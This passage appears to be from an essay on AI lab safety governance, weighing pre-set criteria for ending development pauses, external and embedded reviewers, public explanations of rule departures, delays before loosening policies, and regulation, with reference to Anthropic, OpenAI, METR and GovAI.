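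**Setting the evidence for resuming** in advance can help prevent a precaution from continuing only because nobody said what would end it, and a lab from restarting first and justifying it afterwards. Amazon came closest to using a fixed standard when it retrained and retested its model for radiological risks. OpenAI judged for itself whether its new security was good enough to restart its largest training run. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic's aim for its six-week delay was "a higher standard of alignment and security", which outsiders would find hard to check.

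On the day a pause begins, a lab should decide what evidence would end it, since by then it knows which model and which doubt it is dealing with. If it later finds that the test it chose was a poor one, it should be free to replace the test, as long as it says so before seeing the new result.

With **outside reviewers who can see the data**, a lab is no longer the only judge of its own case. This design has been tried more than the others, since METR has already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with access to private evidence. Under the February policy, reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. The company sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may publish their concerns about the company's conduct as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

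Karnofsky gives two reasons why Anthropic required external review only for very capable models. An unfair reviewer can do a lot of damage, because the company can't easily argue in public about private evidence. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might become donors to them. GovAI replies that a firm commitment to work with reviewers would encourage more of them to set up, and warns that until then Anthropic will be assessing itself.

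Thirty days is too slow for a lab that must decide this week. Amodei has more recently proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could see an unclear result as soon as the lab does and object before a release. They would still be advisers, so their influence depends on how much a public objection would hurt the company.

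A lab that must **publicly explain any departure from its rules** will find it harder to weaken them unnoticed. METR recommended a version of this in 2023, under which a developer that went ahead because of its rivals would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic now promises to report noteworthy departures from the protections it has described and any roadmap goals it misses. It also says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

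There is some evidence that having to publish explanations affects a lab's decisions. After Anthropic published its report on Opus 4's protections, Karnofsky often heard colleagues point out that they would have to explain a proposed change in the next update. But GovAI expects a report that admits to unacceptable risk to cause much less outcry than a broken promise to pause. The explanation may also come months after the decision. That is soon enough if the lab removed a filter, which it can restore, but too late if it published the model's weights, which it can't take back. A lab should have to publish its explanation before it takes an irreversible step.

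Labs could also delay changes to their own rules, as Kydland and Prescott suggested. Anthropic's board must approve a new version of its policy, but the company may publish it on the day it takes effect. Anthropic introduced three new versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026 and another in July. A lab could apply improvements immediately but wait 90 days before applying any change that loosens its rules. It could still correct a bad rule, but it could not loosen one in the week before a launch. GovAI suggests other commitments that would be easy to make, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the roadmap's goals and requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

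All these designs still let the company change its mind. Only a law can prevent that, and it can also bind rivals. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, written when such policies were new, warned that voluntary commitments would probably never be universal or have adequate oversight. GovAI argues that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it really believes the problem is competition. Amodei has since proposed a US law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI.

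However, a bad rule is harder to fix once it is law. Thomas considers it a partial success that Anthropic first tried precise thresholds as a voluntary policy, because the company learned how badly they worked before any government copied them.
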